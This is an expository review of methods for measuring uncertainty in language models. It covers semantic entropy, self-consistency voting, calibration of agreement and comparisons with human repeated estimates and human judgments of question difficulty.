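Semantic entropy can only detect errors that vary across sampled answers. Farquhar and colleagues call these errors confabulations, meaning wrong, arbitrary answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. In their example, a model sometimes gives the correct target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes an incorrect one. If the model had learned the wrong target from its training data and gave it every time, the semantic entropy would be zero, the same as for a consistently correct answer.

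*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often sampled answers that all mean the same thing are wrong. It tested Qwen3-8B and ERNIE-21B on TriviaQA and a set of Chinese questions. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.77 overall, but necessarily 0.5 when the answers were unanimous, because every score was then zero. The results suggest that about 44% of unanimous answers were wrong for Qwen on the Chinese questions, compared with 14% for ERNIE on TriviaQA, so how far we can trust agreement depends heavily on the model and the questions.

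Ma and colleagues' alternative uses the logits instead of the probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits and so don't reflect their overall level. They argue that this level is higher on material that a model has seen often in training. On the unanimous answers, their measure had an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.67, which is better than chance but low enough that the measure would still miss many repeated mistakes.

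Semantic entropy also did badly on questions that were too hard for the model. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared a range of methods on Llama 3.1 8B. Semantic entropy was among the best on TriviaQA and GSM8K. But on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that were difficult even for the best models of 2024, discarding the answers with the highest scores on the counting version did not make the rest more accurate. Asking the model whether its answer was right worked better. Semantic entropy may have failed because a model that can answer very few of the questions will often repeat the same wrong guess across samples.

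These papers disagree about what kind of uncertainty the score measures. Researchers often distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness or ambiguity in the question or the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. Ma and colleagues say that semantic entropy reflects only aleatoric uncertainty. Xia and colleagues say that grouping removes much of the aleatoric uncertainty, leaving a better estimate of the epistemic kind. Neither description seems right, because an ambiguous question and a fact the model has only partly learned can both split the answers seven to three, which gives a score of 0.61 in either case.

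### Deciding which answers mean the same

The score also depends on how the answers are grouped, and requiring entailment in both directions is a strict test. Farquhar and colleagues asked a Llama 2 model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the software put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation.

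Pishehvar and colleagues had a similar problem when they asked for the capital of Australia. Almost all the answers correctly named Canberra, but several added invented details about its region or history, so the score came out close to its maximum. They solved this by extracting a short final answer from each text before grouping. This works when the question has a short answer, and it makes the method much like self-consistency, which uses agreement among final answers as a sign of confidence.

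Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) argue in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* that the main weakness of such methods is how they group answers by meaning. They collected pairs of correct answers, one much longer than the other, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence naming the French capital. Entailment models gave these pairs an average similarity of only 0.29. General-purpose sentence-comparison programs made the opposite mistake, giving an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs that differed only in the key fact.

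Hoche and colleagues trained their own comparison program on answers from Llama 3.1 8B. They taught it to treat two correct answers to a question as similar, and a correct and an incorrect answer as different. Using this program raised the average AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.61 to 0.73 across 18 combinations of model and question set, some with questions about images.

This training never includes two matching wrong answers, so the program might have learned to put wrong answers in separate groups even when they agree. That would raise the AUROC without measuring agreement any better. However, Hoche and colleagues report that the program does group repeated wrong answers together.

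The size of the improvement is less certain. On TriviaQA, the average AUROC rose from 0.58 to 0.84, but 0.58 is unusually low. With entailment-based grouping, Kuhn and colleagues got 0.83 on TriviaQA, and Ma and colleagues got 0.70 and 0.75. These studies used different models and sampling settings, so the comparison is rough. The new program may have helped so much partly because the standard one did especially badly on these models' answers.

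Other work suggests that the choice of grouping method can matter very little. In *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026) represented each answer's meaning as a list of numbers and grouped answers whose numbers were close. Across four older models and five sets of questions, their method had the best or joint best AUROC in 15 of the 20 cases.

But many of the gains were small. For Falcon 7B on TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.796, compared with 0.791 for the standard method, each with a margin of about 0.02. Raveendran and colleagues had also tuned their method on questions with known answers, which the standard method doesn't need. Their results suggest that a simpler grouping method can work about as well as the standard one, but are weaker evidence that it works better. They also found little difference between getting a group's probability by counting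 and by summing probabilities. For Falcon and the base version of Llama 2, the AUROCs for the two approaches were always within about 0.013 of each other.

### Questions with no correct answer

All these tests compare semantic entropy with errors, and a question of preference has no correct answer. If we ask a model whether to take a job abroad or stay near a sick parent, semantic entropy still measures how much its answers differ in meaning. But we can't use the evidence that high scores predict mistakes to interpret a high score here.

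No published study appears to have applied semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, to questions about values or choices. The closest work uses ordinary entropy on fixed answers. *The Silicon Society Cookbook*, a 2026 paper on simulating societies with language models, ranks survey questions by the entropy of their answers. The questions allow only two answers, such as "Yes" or "No", so there are no differently worded answers to group.

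*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) uses the entropy of people's answers to find questions on which they disagree. It generally leaves out any yes-or-no question on which more than 70% of people gave the same answer. A 70–30 split has an entropy of 0.61 nats, the same as the ten answers about Turkey. But those answers came from one model asked repeatedly, whereas these come from many people who answered once each and may all have been sure of their answers.

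*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) explains two drawbacks of using entropy to measure consistency. If a researcher keeps only the most likely answer to each version of a question, two opposite answers count the same whether the model gave each a probability of 51% or 99%. Entropy also falls slowly as agreement increases, and is still about half its maximum for two options when eight out of nine answers agree.

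Semantic entropy would be most useful when a model answers a question of preference at length, but the answers would then need a different grouping rule. "Take the job" and "Take the job, but visit every month" recommend the same choice, but the standard method would separate them because only the second entails the first. A researcher studying choices should group answers by the option they favour, while one studying reasons might want to keep these two apart. Evasive answers can also produce a score of zero even though the model has expressed no preference, because ten answers that all say it depends on the family form one group.

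Answers can split evenly between two options for different reasons, even when each answer clearly picks one. The model may value the options about equally, so that its logits favour neither. The question may be unclear, so that the model reads it one way in some answers and another way in the rest, with a firm preference under each reading. Or the model may have small logit gaps on every question of this kind. In the portfolio study, for example, an advantage of 2 units of utility at a temperature of 1 corresponds to an entropy of 0.20 nats for Gemma 4 31B and 0.69 for Llama 3.1 8B.

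To tell these explanations apart, a researcher could change the question and see what happens to the split.

| Reason for an even split | If the question is made more specific | If one option is made slightly better |
|---|---|---|
| Options of nearly equal value | Answers stay split | Answers move towards the better option |
| Unclear question | Answers agree under each reading | Little change if preferences under each reading are strong |
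| Small logit gaps throughout | Answers stay split | Little change |

Something like the first test already exists for factual questions. Xia and colleagues describe a method by Hou and others for writing several clarified versions of a question and sampling answers to each. For example, a model asked which of two cities is better could read the question as asking where to live or where to visit. If the two readings are equally common and the model always picks one city to live in and the other to visit, the pooled answers have an entropy of 0.69 nats. The entropy within each reading is zero, so all the variation comes from the question's ambiguity. If the answers remain evenly split under both readings, the ambiguity explains none of the variation.

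The second test is harder to interpret, because a slight improvement to one option, such as a small raise in the job abroad, may also fail to settle a hard choice. A model with small gaps throughout would produce the same result for a different reason. Adding some easy comparisons would help tell the two cases apart, since the model with small gaps would vary on those too.

A score of zero is also hard to interpret, because a position effect can produce it even when the options are identical, as in the portfolio study. If a model always picks the first option, its answers have an entropy of zero in each order, but 0.69 nats when the researcher combines both orders and groups the answers by content. It is therefore best to compute the score separately for each order and check whether the model chooses the same option most often in both.

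## Self-consistency and repeated estimates from one person

Researchers can sample several answers to a question and measure how much the answers differ, as semantic entropy does, or use them to choose one. Self-consistency chooses the most common final answer. Developers often also treat the share of samples that gave that answer as the model's confidence in it.

### Voting over reasoning traces

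Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method for problems that take several steps in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. Their prompts contained a few worked solutions so that the model would write out its reasoning before answering. They sampled 40 solutions to each question at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7 and counted only the final answers. This raised accuracy on the school maths problems of GSM8K in every model they tried.

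| Model | Greedy decoding | Vote of 40 samples |
|---|---|---|
| UL2 20B | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| LaMDA 137B | 17.1% | 27.7% |
| PaLM 540B | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1% | 78.0% |

The proposed explanation for why voting helps is that correct solutions agree with one another more than incorrect ones do. Suppose a model gets a sum right 40% of the time and otherwise gives one of six wrong numbers, each 10% of the time. The right answer will win nearly every vote among 40 samples, although most of the samples are wrong. If the model is still right 40% of the time but the question has only two possible answers, the wrong solutions all agree, and a majority of eleven samples is right only 25% of the time. Voting also can't help a model that is guessing. On a task that required tracking coin flips, UL2 was right 50.4% of the time with greedy decoding and 50.5% with voting.

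When Wang and colleagues weighted each PaLM solution by its full probability instead of counting all solutions equally, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 74.4% to 59.9%. More probable solutions already appear more often among the samples, so weighting counts their probability twice. It also favours short solutions, because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole text.

### Why temperature has no simple effect on the answer

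The vote estimates how often the model would give each answer, whatever reasoning led to it. If r is a reasoning trace and a is a final answer, that choice probability is

P(a) = Σ_r P(r) · P(a | r)

The sum runs over every trace the model could write. P(r) is the probability of trace r, and P(a | r) is the probability of answer a once the model has written r. A finished trace often nearly determines the answer, so P(a | r) is close to 0 or 1, and most of the variation in the answers then comes from which trace the software samples. The answers may still hardly vary, as when Foster's models wrote different traces and chose the same letter.

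For a one-token choice between two options, lowering the temperature always makes the answers more consistent, unless the options are exactly tied. This is no longer true when the model reasons first. Suppose we ask a model whether to take a job abroad or stay near a sick parent. At T = 1, its reasoning starts with the salary 40% of the time, the parent's illness 35% of the time and the risk of regret 25% of the time. Starting with the salary always leads it to recommend the job, and the other two openings always lead it to recommend staying. If temperature affects only the choice of opening, the results are as follows:

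| Temperature | Starts with salary | Starts with illness | Starts with regret | Take the job | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37% | 34% | 29% | 37% | 63% |
| 1 | 40% | 35% | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 36% | 18% | 46% | 54% |
| 0.25 | 58% | 34% | 9% | 58% | 42% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

As the temperature falls from 2 to 0.5, the answers become more evenly split. Just below 0.4, the majority answer switches from staying to taking the job, and at zero the model always takes the job. Greedy decoding and voting can therefore give opposite answers. Greedy decoding follows the most probable opening, which leads to the job, while a vote at T = 1 combines answers from the two less probable openings, which both lead to staying. In a maths problem, the most probable line of reasoning can likewise contain a mistake that most of the others don't.

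### What a vote does to a 70–30 split

If one sample gives the favoured answer with probability p, the chance that it wins a majority of eleven is

Σ (from k = 6 to 11) C(11, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(11−k)

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of eleven. With p at 0.7, this comes to 92%.

| Favoured answer, one sample | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 | Majority of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
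| 55% | 59% | 63% | 74% |
| 70% | 84% | 92% | over 99% |
| 90% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If a model chooses one of two tokens 70% of the time, a majority vote of eleven samples selects that token 92% of the time. Cutting the temperature to about a third would have the same effect. Voting is useful on a factual question if the favoured answer is right. If the right answer is the one that comes up 30% of the time, the vote selects it only 8% of the time.

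Questions of preference have no right answer, and the 70–30 split may be the most interesting result, but taking a majority vote discards it. With enough samples, a model that chooses an option 55% of the time and one that chooses it 95% of the time are both recorded as choosing it. Voting would also misrepresent the people in Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment who wanted a mix of two lotteries, because someone who deliberately answered A, B, A would be recorded as preferring A. A researcher who has sampled eleven answers can report the share for each option without collecting more, though with so few samples a share of 70% has a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

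### Agreement as a sign of being right

Temperature affects how well agreement among a model's repeated answers predicts that they are right. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models each question in a general-knowledge test ten times. Each question had four options, and the models had to answer immediately with a letter. The table shows the share of questions on which at least nine of the ten answers agreed, and how often those consistent answers were right.

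| Model | Consistent, T = 0.3 | Consistent, T = 0.7 | Consistent, T = 1 | Right when consistent, T = 0.3 | Right when consistent, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53% | 25% | 11% | 81% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 79% | 62% | 50% | 73% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 96% | 94% | 81% | 83% |

For the two small models, nine matching answers are better evidence of correctness at a high temperature, because only a large gap between the logits can produce them. The 70-billion-parameter model gives nine matching answers on nearly every question even at T = 1. Its consistent answers are right 83% of the time, hardly more than its overall accuracy of 80.5%, so its consistency is very weak evidence that an answer is right.

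Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found the same problem on harder questions. The data were 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected from three sizes of GPT-4.1, a model family from 2025. Each participant compared two set-ups on the same questions, sampling 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1. Some compared the smallest model, nano, with the middle one, mini. Others compared mini with and without step-by-step reasoning, or mini with the full model. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. The six set-ups and two sets of questions make twelve cells.

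Ding defined agreement as the share of the 50 samples that gave the most common answer, and correlated it with whether that answer was right.

| Set-up | Mean agreement, GPQA | Most common answer right, GPQA | Wrong when agreement is at least 80%, GPQA | Correlation, GPQA | Correlation, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 76% | 40% | 50% | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Mini (against nano) | 83% | 51% | 43% | 0.30 | 0.59 |
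| Mini, no reasoning prompt | 80% | 52% | 39% | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| Mini, step-by-step reasoning | 79% | 58% | 28% | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Mini (against full model) | 82% | 52% | 36% | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Full GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 48% | 0.20 | 0.31 |

All twelve correlations are positive and none is above 0.6. They slightly understate the relationship, because a rank correlation with a right-or-wrong outcome can't reach 1. If half the answers are right and no two questions have the same level of agreement, the maximum is about 0.87. Even so, agreement leaves most of the difference between right and wrong answers unexplained.

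Samples from the full GPT-4.1 model agreed with each other the most, but the model was no more accurate than mini. On 77% of GPQA entries, at least 80% of its samples gave the same answer, and 48% of those answers were wrong (95% interval 40% to 56%). Nano's error rate was about the same, but its samples agreed that often on only half of its entries.

Many of these errors recur when different people ask the same question. On 28% of the GPQA questions given to GPT-4.1, every participant who asked the question got a wrong answer with high agreement, even though participants wrote their own prompts. Ding acknowledges that a few of the official answers may be wrong, which would make the model look less accurate than it is.

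Position effects may explain some of the agreement. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in every order for only 56% of them, and mini's for 35%. Both models chose the last option about 15% of the time, whatever it contained, compared with 25% for an even split. Mini's accuracy also fell from 50% to 29%. A constant bias against the last option wouldn't explain that drop, because the correct answers were spread evenly over the four positions before shuffling. The drop could be due to chance, given the small number of questions, or the model's training data may have included the questions in their published order.

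Ding also ran a smaller check on three Claude models, with mixed results. It used ten samples on each of 48 questions, at a temperature Ding could not set. Opus 4.7 had the highest agreement of the three, but 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. For Sonnet 4.6 the figure was 20%, and its agreement had a correlation of 0.74 with correctness, well above any in the main study. Agreement between models from different companies was not much more reliable. GPT-4.1 and Sonnet were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them, about twice as many as their general answering patterns would predict.

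Stopping once the samples reached a consensus saved money. In Ding's simulation, this took an average of 20 samples instead of 50, with the same error rate.

### Calibrating agreement

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, got much better results from agreement. They wanted to match a model's stated confidence to its accuracy without knowing the right answers or drawing many samples, so that answers given with 70% confidence would be right 70% of the time.

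The self-consistency of an answer is the probability that another independent response to the same prompt would agree with it. For a given question, this is the choice probability of that answer. A second response either agrees or doesn't, so one pair of responses gives little information about a single question, but pairs can be pooled over many questions. Suppose there are 100 questions on which the model's token probabilities imply a confidence of about 90%, and the second response agrees with the first on 70 of them. Calibrating on these pairs lowers the confidence to 70% for all answers with similar token probabilities. After that, a new question needs only one response.

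The test covered 36 combinations of nine open-weight reasoning models and five question sets. Confidence and accuracy differed by an average of 20 percentage points with raw token probabilities and by 7 after the correction. Measuring agreement directly with 100 samples per question left a gap of 9 points but separated right answers from wrong ones much better, with an AUROC of 0.84 compared with 0.65.

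This seems to conflict with the audit, where the gap for GPT-4.1 on GPQA was 41 points. The questions probably account for much of the difference. Most of Zollo and colleagues' questions were easier, and they had no lettered options, so a model could not agree with itself just by favouring one letter. Their models were also trained to reason, and in Ding's data, asking mini to reason step by step narrowed its gap on GPQA from 30 points to 22. But the correction is limited by the agreement it learns from. Zollo and colleagues prove that their confidence scores approach the true rate of agreement as the number of questions grows, and they note that a model that keeps repeating a mistake will still get a high score.

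For a question of preference, a researcher would want to know the rate of agreement itself. Pooling is less suitable there because it averages over questions with similar scores. If a model's responses to a question split 70–30, two of them agree 58% of the time. But a pooled agreement rate of 58% could come from 100 questions that all split this way, or from 16 on which the model never varies and 84 on which it is evenly divided.

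### Two guesses from one person

People's repeated answers can be combined too. Vul and Pashler (2008) asked people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then unexpectedly asked them for a second, different guess, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of the two guesses was closer to the truth than either guess alone, and the benefit was larger after the delay. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment in *Measuring the crowd within again*, using a plan registered in advance. The table gives the mean squared error, in squared percentage points.

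| Study | Delay | People | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler | None | 255 | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Vul and Pashler | Three weeks | 173 | 542 | 610 | 447 |
| Steegen and colleagues | None | 471 | 589 | 615 | 541 |
| Steegen and colleagues | Three weeks | 140 | 517 | 589 | 467 |

Part of this result is arithmetic. For any two guesses, the squared error of their average equals the mean of their squared errors minus a quarter of the squared difference between them. Suppose the true figure is 32% and someone guesses 20% and then 50%. The squared errors are 144 and 324, with a mean of 234. The guesses differ by 30, and a quarter of 30² is 225, so their average, 35%, has a squared error of 9. Whenever the two guesses differ, their average has a smaller squared error than the mean of their squared errors, whatever the person knows.

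The average of a person's two guesses was closer to the truth than the first guess, so the second guess must have contained information that the first did not. If people had made their second guess by adding random noise to the first, the average would have been further from the truth. Vul and Pashler concluded that a person's knowledge is like a probability distribution and that each guess is a sample from it.

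The effect of the delay is less certain. In the original study, averaging reduced the error of the first guess by 47 without a delay and by 95 with one. In the replication, the reductions were 48 and 50, a difference well within chance. The errors in the table imply that the two guesses were typically further apart after three weeks in both studies, by 23 points rather than 19 in the original and 19 rather than 16 in the replication. By the formula above, a larger difference makes averaging more useful, but in the replication the delayed guess was also considerably worse than the first, which cancelled the gain.

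If people's answers are samples from what they know, the variation in their answers reflects their knowledge as well as error, as it does in a language model. However, the experiment doesn't show that people vary this way unprompted, because the instructions asked for a different guess. Someone who has just said 20% may look for a reason to go higher, which is more like deliberately changing the answer than drawing one at random.

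Most of a person's error also stays the same from one guess to the next. In the replication without a delay, the average squared error was 602 for one guess and 541 for the average of two. If further guesses were as accurate and as similar to each other as these, averaging an unlimited number of them would only reduce the error to about 480. Averaging over different people usually helps more, as Azarov, Sanborn and colleagues (2025) note in *Reducing the Sampling Dependency Between Visual Numerosity Estimates Improves Aggregated Estimation Accuracy*, a conference abstract. They found that the average of one person's estimates of how many objects are in view is more accurate when the estimates depend less on each other.

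### Repeated estimates from a model

Estimates that a model gives in separate conversations are independent, so averaging enough of them would remove all the sampling noise and leave only the error they share. In *Probing LLM World Models*, Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025) cite Vul and Pashler's result as a parallel and test ways of combining such estimates. They asked people and ten older models how many marbles, sweets or coins would fill various containers. They took 30 samples per question from the models at a temperature of 1, each with a reasoning trace.

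The table gives the average error as a multiple of the true number, so 0.5 means the estimates were off by half the true number on average. Greedy decoding has no human equivalent.

| Source of estimates | Median | Most common answer | Mean | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human survey | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.91 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.94 | 4.80 | 2.80 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.49 | 1.07 | 3.12 | 6.55 |
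| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.64 | 0.73 | 1,588 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.29 | 1.04 |

The median did best for all ten models. Self-consistency works poorly for such questions because it counts estimates of 99 and 101 as different answers. The mean fails because a few samples are far too large. People's mean was also worse than their median, but not nearly as bad as GPT-3.5's. The human estimates came from a crowd, so they don't show how one person's guesses vary.

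These results support only part of the parallel. Repeated samples from a model contain information that greedy decoding misses, just as a person's second guess contains information that the first did not. But averaging, which worked for Vul and Pashler's participants, was worse than greedy decoding for several models, including GPT-4. The difference may be partly due to the questions, because percentages cannot exceed 100, while estimates of a number of marbles have no upper limit. For GPT-4, the most capable model, the median was also barely better than the greedy answer. Answering zero every time would have given an error of 1.00.

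Asking for several estimates in one response takes less compute than asking for each separately, but the estimates are then no longer independent. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) compared a single estimate with five weighted estimates given in one response. In one example, a model had to judge how likely it was that a keen birdwatcher drove a lorry for a living and belonged to a birdwatching club. It answered 2% when asked for one estimate, and 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5% when asked for five, with a weighted average of 1.9%. The five estimates look like a spread built around one judgment, though a single example can't establish that.

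Asking for five estimates had mixed and mostly small effects across six model set-ups. The largest effects came from a test in which the model was told that an event had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the correct answer was 100%. There, asking for five estimates increased the error by about 10 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and reduced it by 4 in Claude Sonnet 5.5. In a later experiment, Jhang found that asking for weights changed the estimates themselves, which raised the error on probability problems by 2.75 points. Using the weights to compute the average changed the error by only 0.05 points.

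As Jhang points out, the model generates each of the five estimates with the earlier ones in its context, whereas the human studies separated the guesses in time. In terms of the sum over traces, five estimates in one response come from a single trace, while five new conversations sample five traces, which may start from different considerations. Vul and Pashler's participants were between these two cases, since they finished all eight questions before guessing again but could still remember some of their answers. The closest test for a model would be to ask for a second, different guess later in the same conversation and compare the average of the two guesses with the first guess alone.

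## Whether models vary on the questions that people find hard

If a model's answers varied most on the questions that people find hard, this would be good evidence that the model varies as people do, because the softmax rule doesn't guarantee that pattern. To test this, a researcher can measure how hard people find each question and how much the model's answers to it vary, then check whether the two are positively correlated.

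Researchers rarely ask the same people the same questions again, so they usually measure difficulty by how long people take, how often they are wrong or how much they disagree. These measures are at least loosely related. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), people judged the same moral scenarios several times, and their answers were less stable on the harder ones. People also agreed less with one another on the scenarios where individuals' answers were less stable. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), people disagreed more on questions that took them longer, but the correlation was only 0.31. A model could therefore match one measure of difficulty but not another.

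### Choosing between two explanations

*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) compares people and models on 160 questions about everyday events. Abductive reasoning means finding the best explanation for facts that could have more than one. In one question, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they" have to make something seem like part of the act. The participant decides whether this was because Alec jumped up in front of everyone or because his phone rang during a performance, which is the correct answer.

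The 120 participants each answered 40 questions, with about 30 people answering each question. On average, they were right 78.8% of the time. Nobody answered a question twice, so the data show which questions people disagreed on but not whether the same person would answer differently if asked again.

Arthur gave the questions to eight language models with greedy decoding, then sampled answers from three of them: DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. All three write a reasoning trace before answering. At each sampling temperature, R1 answered every question 10 times and the other two 25 times, and Arthur took the majority answer. The table gives the correlation between whether the model's answer was right and the share of people who answered correctly.

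| Model | T = 0 | Recommended temperature | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.42 | 0.51 (T = 1) | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.53 | 0.51 (T = 0.6) | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.60 | 0.63 (T = 0.6) | 0.54 |

The models tended to fail on the same questions as people. When R1 used greedy decoding, people were right 82.5% of the time on the questions it got right, but only 47.8% of the time on those it got wrong. Greedy decoding involves no random sampling, so this shared difficulty comes from the network and not from sampling noise.

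Sampling changed the correlations by at most 0.09, and in no consistent direction. The models got only 17 to 25 of the 160 questions wrong with greedy decoding, so a few answers can change a correlation by a large amount. By a rough calculation, correcting four errors on questions that nearly everyone gets right would raise GPT-OSS-20B's correlation from 0.42 to 0.51.

Even a clear effect of temperature would not show whether the sampled answers vary on the questions people find hard, because a majority vote discards the variation. A more direct test would compare the share of runs that gave each answer with the share of people who gave it.

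### How long the model reasons

A model can use more computation on a harder question by writing a longer reasoning trace, which it can't do when it answers in one token. Arthur correlated the length of each model's reasoning with people's average response time, adjusting for the length of the question because longer questions take longer to read.

| Model | T = 0, one run | Recommended temperature, average of runs | T = 2, average of runs |
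|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

People take longer over hard choices, as the drift-diffusion model predicts, and these models wrote more on the questions that took people longer. For GPT-OSS-120B, the larger of OpenAI's two models, the correlation between reasoning length and human response time was 0.55 with greedy decoding alone. Its reasoning length explained about 30% of the variation in response times that question length did not. Allowing for noise in the human times, Arthur estimates that this is 35% of what any measure could explain.

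At the recommended temperatures, the correlation rose in all three models, though the rise for R1 could be due to chance. The greedy figure comes from a single run and the others from an average of 10 or 25 runs, so the comparison changes both the temperature and the number of runs. It therefore doesn't establish that randomness made the reasoning more human. Arthur suggests that averaging removes chance variation in individual runs, much as averaging over participants does.

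The variation between runs fits this explanation. At a temperature of 1, the length of a single GPT-OSS-20B trace for a typical question differed from the average by a factor of about 1.5. Averaging 25 runs reduces that factor to about 1.1. At a temperature of 2, the factor was about 5 for single runs and still about 1.4 for the average of 25. Sampling noise at that temperature therefore hides much of the relationship with human response times. Comparing the greedy run with one sampled run would show whether temperature has any benefit apart from averaging.

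Arthur also checked whether the variance in trace length across runs helped predict human response times beyond what the average length predicted. It added nothing detectable, with correlations between −0.12 and 0.08. If a model's erratic reasoning were like a person's hesitation, we might have expected people to be slower on questions where trace length varied more. But the check is weak because it measures only variation in the amount of text, and a model can write traces of very different lengths that all reach the same answer.

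### Uncertainty compared question by question

Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) compared models' uncertainty with people's more directly in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*. They tested 30 open-weight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, reading the probabilities of the possible answers instead of sampling. They measured people's uncertainty by the entropy of a group's answers to each question and, where available, the average response time.

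The match was clearest on about 420 four-option general-knowledge questions answered by older adults, where the correlations with people's entropy were mostly weak to moderate. On reading comprehension, only some models showed a relationship. Moore and colleagues also used thousands of survey questions with no correct answer, such as one asking for something that might protect you from the sun at the beach. These are the closest to questions of preference, and the correlations were consistently positive but very weak. When models answered general-knowledge questions in their own words, almost none of the measures tracked people's response times.

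Larger models did not match people better. Instruction tuning made the match worse on nearly every measure. Jang and colleagues similarly found that instruction tuning makes models worse at following stated probabilities.

The network seems to contain some information about which questions people find hard that doesn't show up in its answers. Moore and colleagues trained a linear formula to predict the entropy of people's answers from the network's internal activity. For Gemma 2 9B, the predictions correlated at about 0.6 with the actual entropy on questions left out of the training, compared with 0.32 for the best measure based on output probabilities. This doesn't show that the questions are hard for the model, because the formula learned from human data and may have picked up on topics or wordings that people find hard but that don't influence the model's choice.

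Two other comparisons found a weak match between model and human variation. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) examined judgments of whether a statement follows from a text or an image. The median correlation across models between a model's entropy and human disagreement was 0.24 for texts and 0.15 for images. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) prompted models several times to rate each tweet. The ratings that varied most between people were not reliably the ones that varied most between a model's runs. Models can also differ from people in the total amount of variation. *CogGym* (2026) reports that samples at a temperature of 1 recovered 72% of the variability among people for GPT-5.2 but only 10% for Claude Opus.

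All these human figures measure disagreement between people, so a model could vary on the questions where individuals waver and still match them poorly.

### A fixed network has no internal noise

When people judge the same faint image twice, their senses and brains may register it differently each time. A fixed model computes the same logits whenever it gets the same input, apart from the rounding differences on busy servers.

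In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) wanted to apply a test of confidence from neuroscience that relies on variation between trials of equal difficulty. Showing a model the same image repeatedly would produce the same logits each time, so they made many images with equally strong evidence for the right answer and varied details that should not matter, such as the exact pattern of visual noise or the position of a shape.

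The theory behind the test says that an observer receives the true evidence plus some random error:

d = Δ + ε

Here Δ is the strength of the evidence in the image, positive if it favours one answer and negative if it favours the other, and ε is the error. The observer chooses according to the sign of d, and the size of d determines how confident she should be.

Suppose Δ is positive, so a positive d gives the right answer, and suppose the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The average size of d is then as follows.

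| Strength of evidence Δ | Chance of being right | Average size of d when right | Average size of d when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 84% | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 98% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

As the evidence gets stronger, confidence rises on right answers and falls on wrong ones. It falls on wrong ones because an observer who gets an easy question wrong has usually been pushed only just past the dividing line. On a graph, the two trends spread apart in a pattern that Kumaran and colleagues call a folded X. A score that only reflected how easy the image was would rise on wrong answers too.

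They tested whether the gap between the logits of the two answers behaves like d. The model had to decide which of two noise patches had higher contrast, which of two circles was larger, or whether a shape was round or angular. They looked for four signs:

- The model chooses an answer more often as the evidence for it grows.
- The logit gap moves steadily towards that answer.
- Among images of equal difficulty, answers with a larger gap are more often right.
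- The gap follows the folded X.

The version of Qwen 2.5 7B that accepts images showed all four on all three tasks. In the contrast task, the strength of the evidence distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.86, and the logit gap with an AUROC of 0.91. So the gap contained information about each image that the image's official difficulty did not. Two Gemma models and Gemini Flash 3 gave similar results, except that Gemma 3's gap on wrong answers stayed level in the contrast task when it should have fallen. Kumaran and colleagues left out one of Gemma 4's tasks because the model performed close to chance on it.

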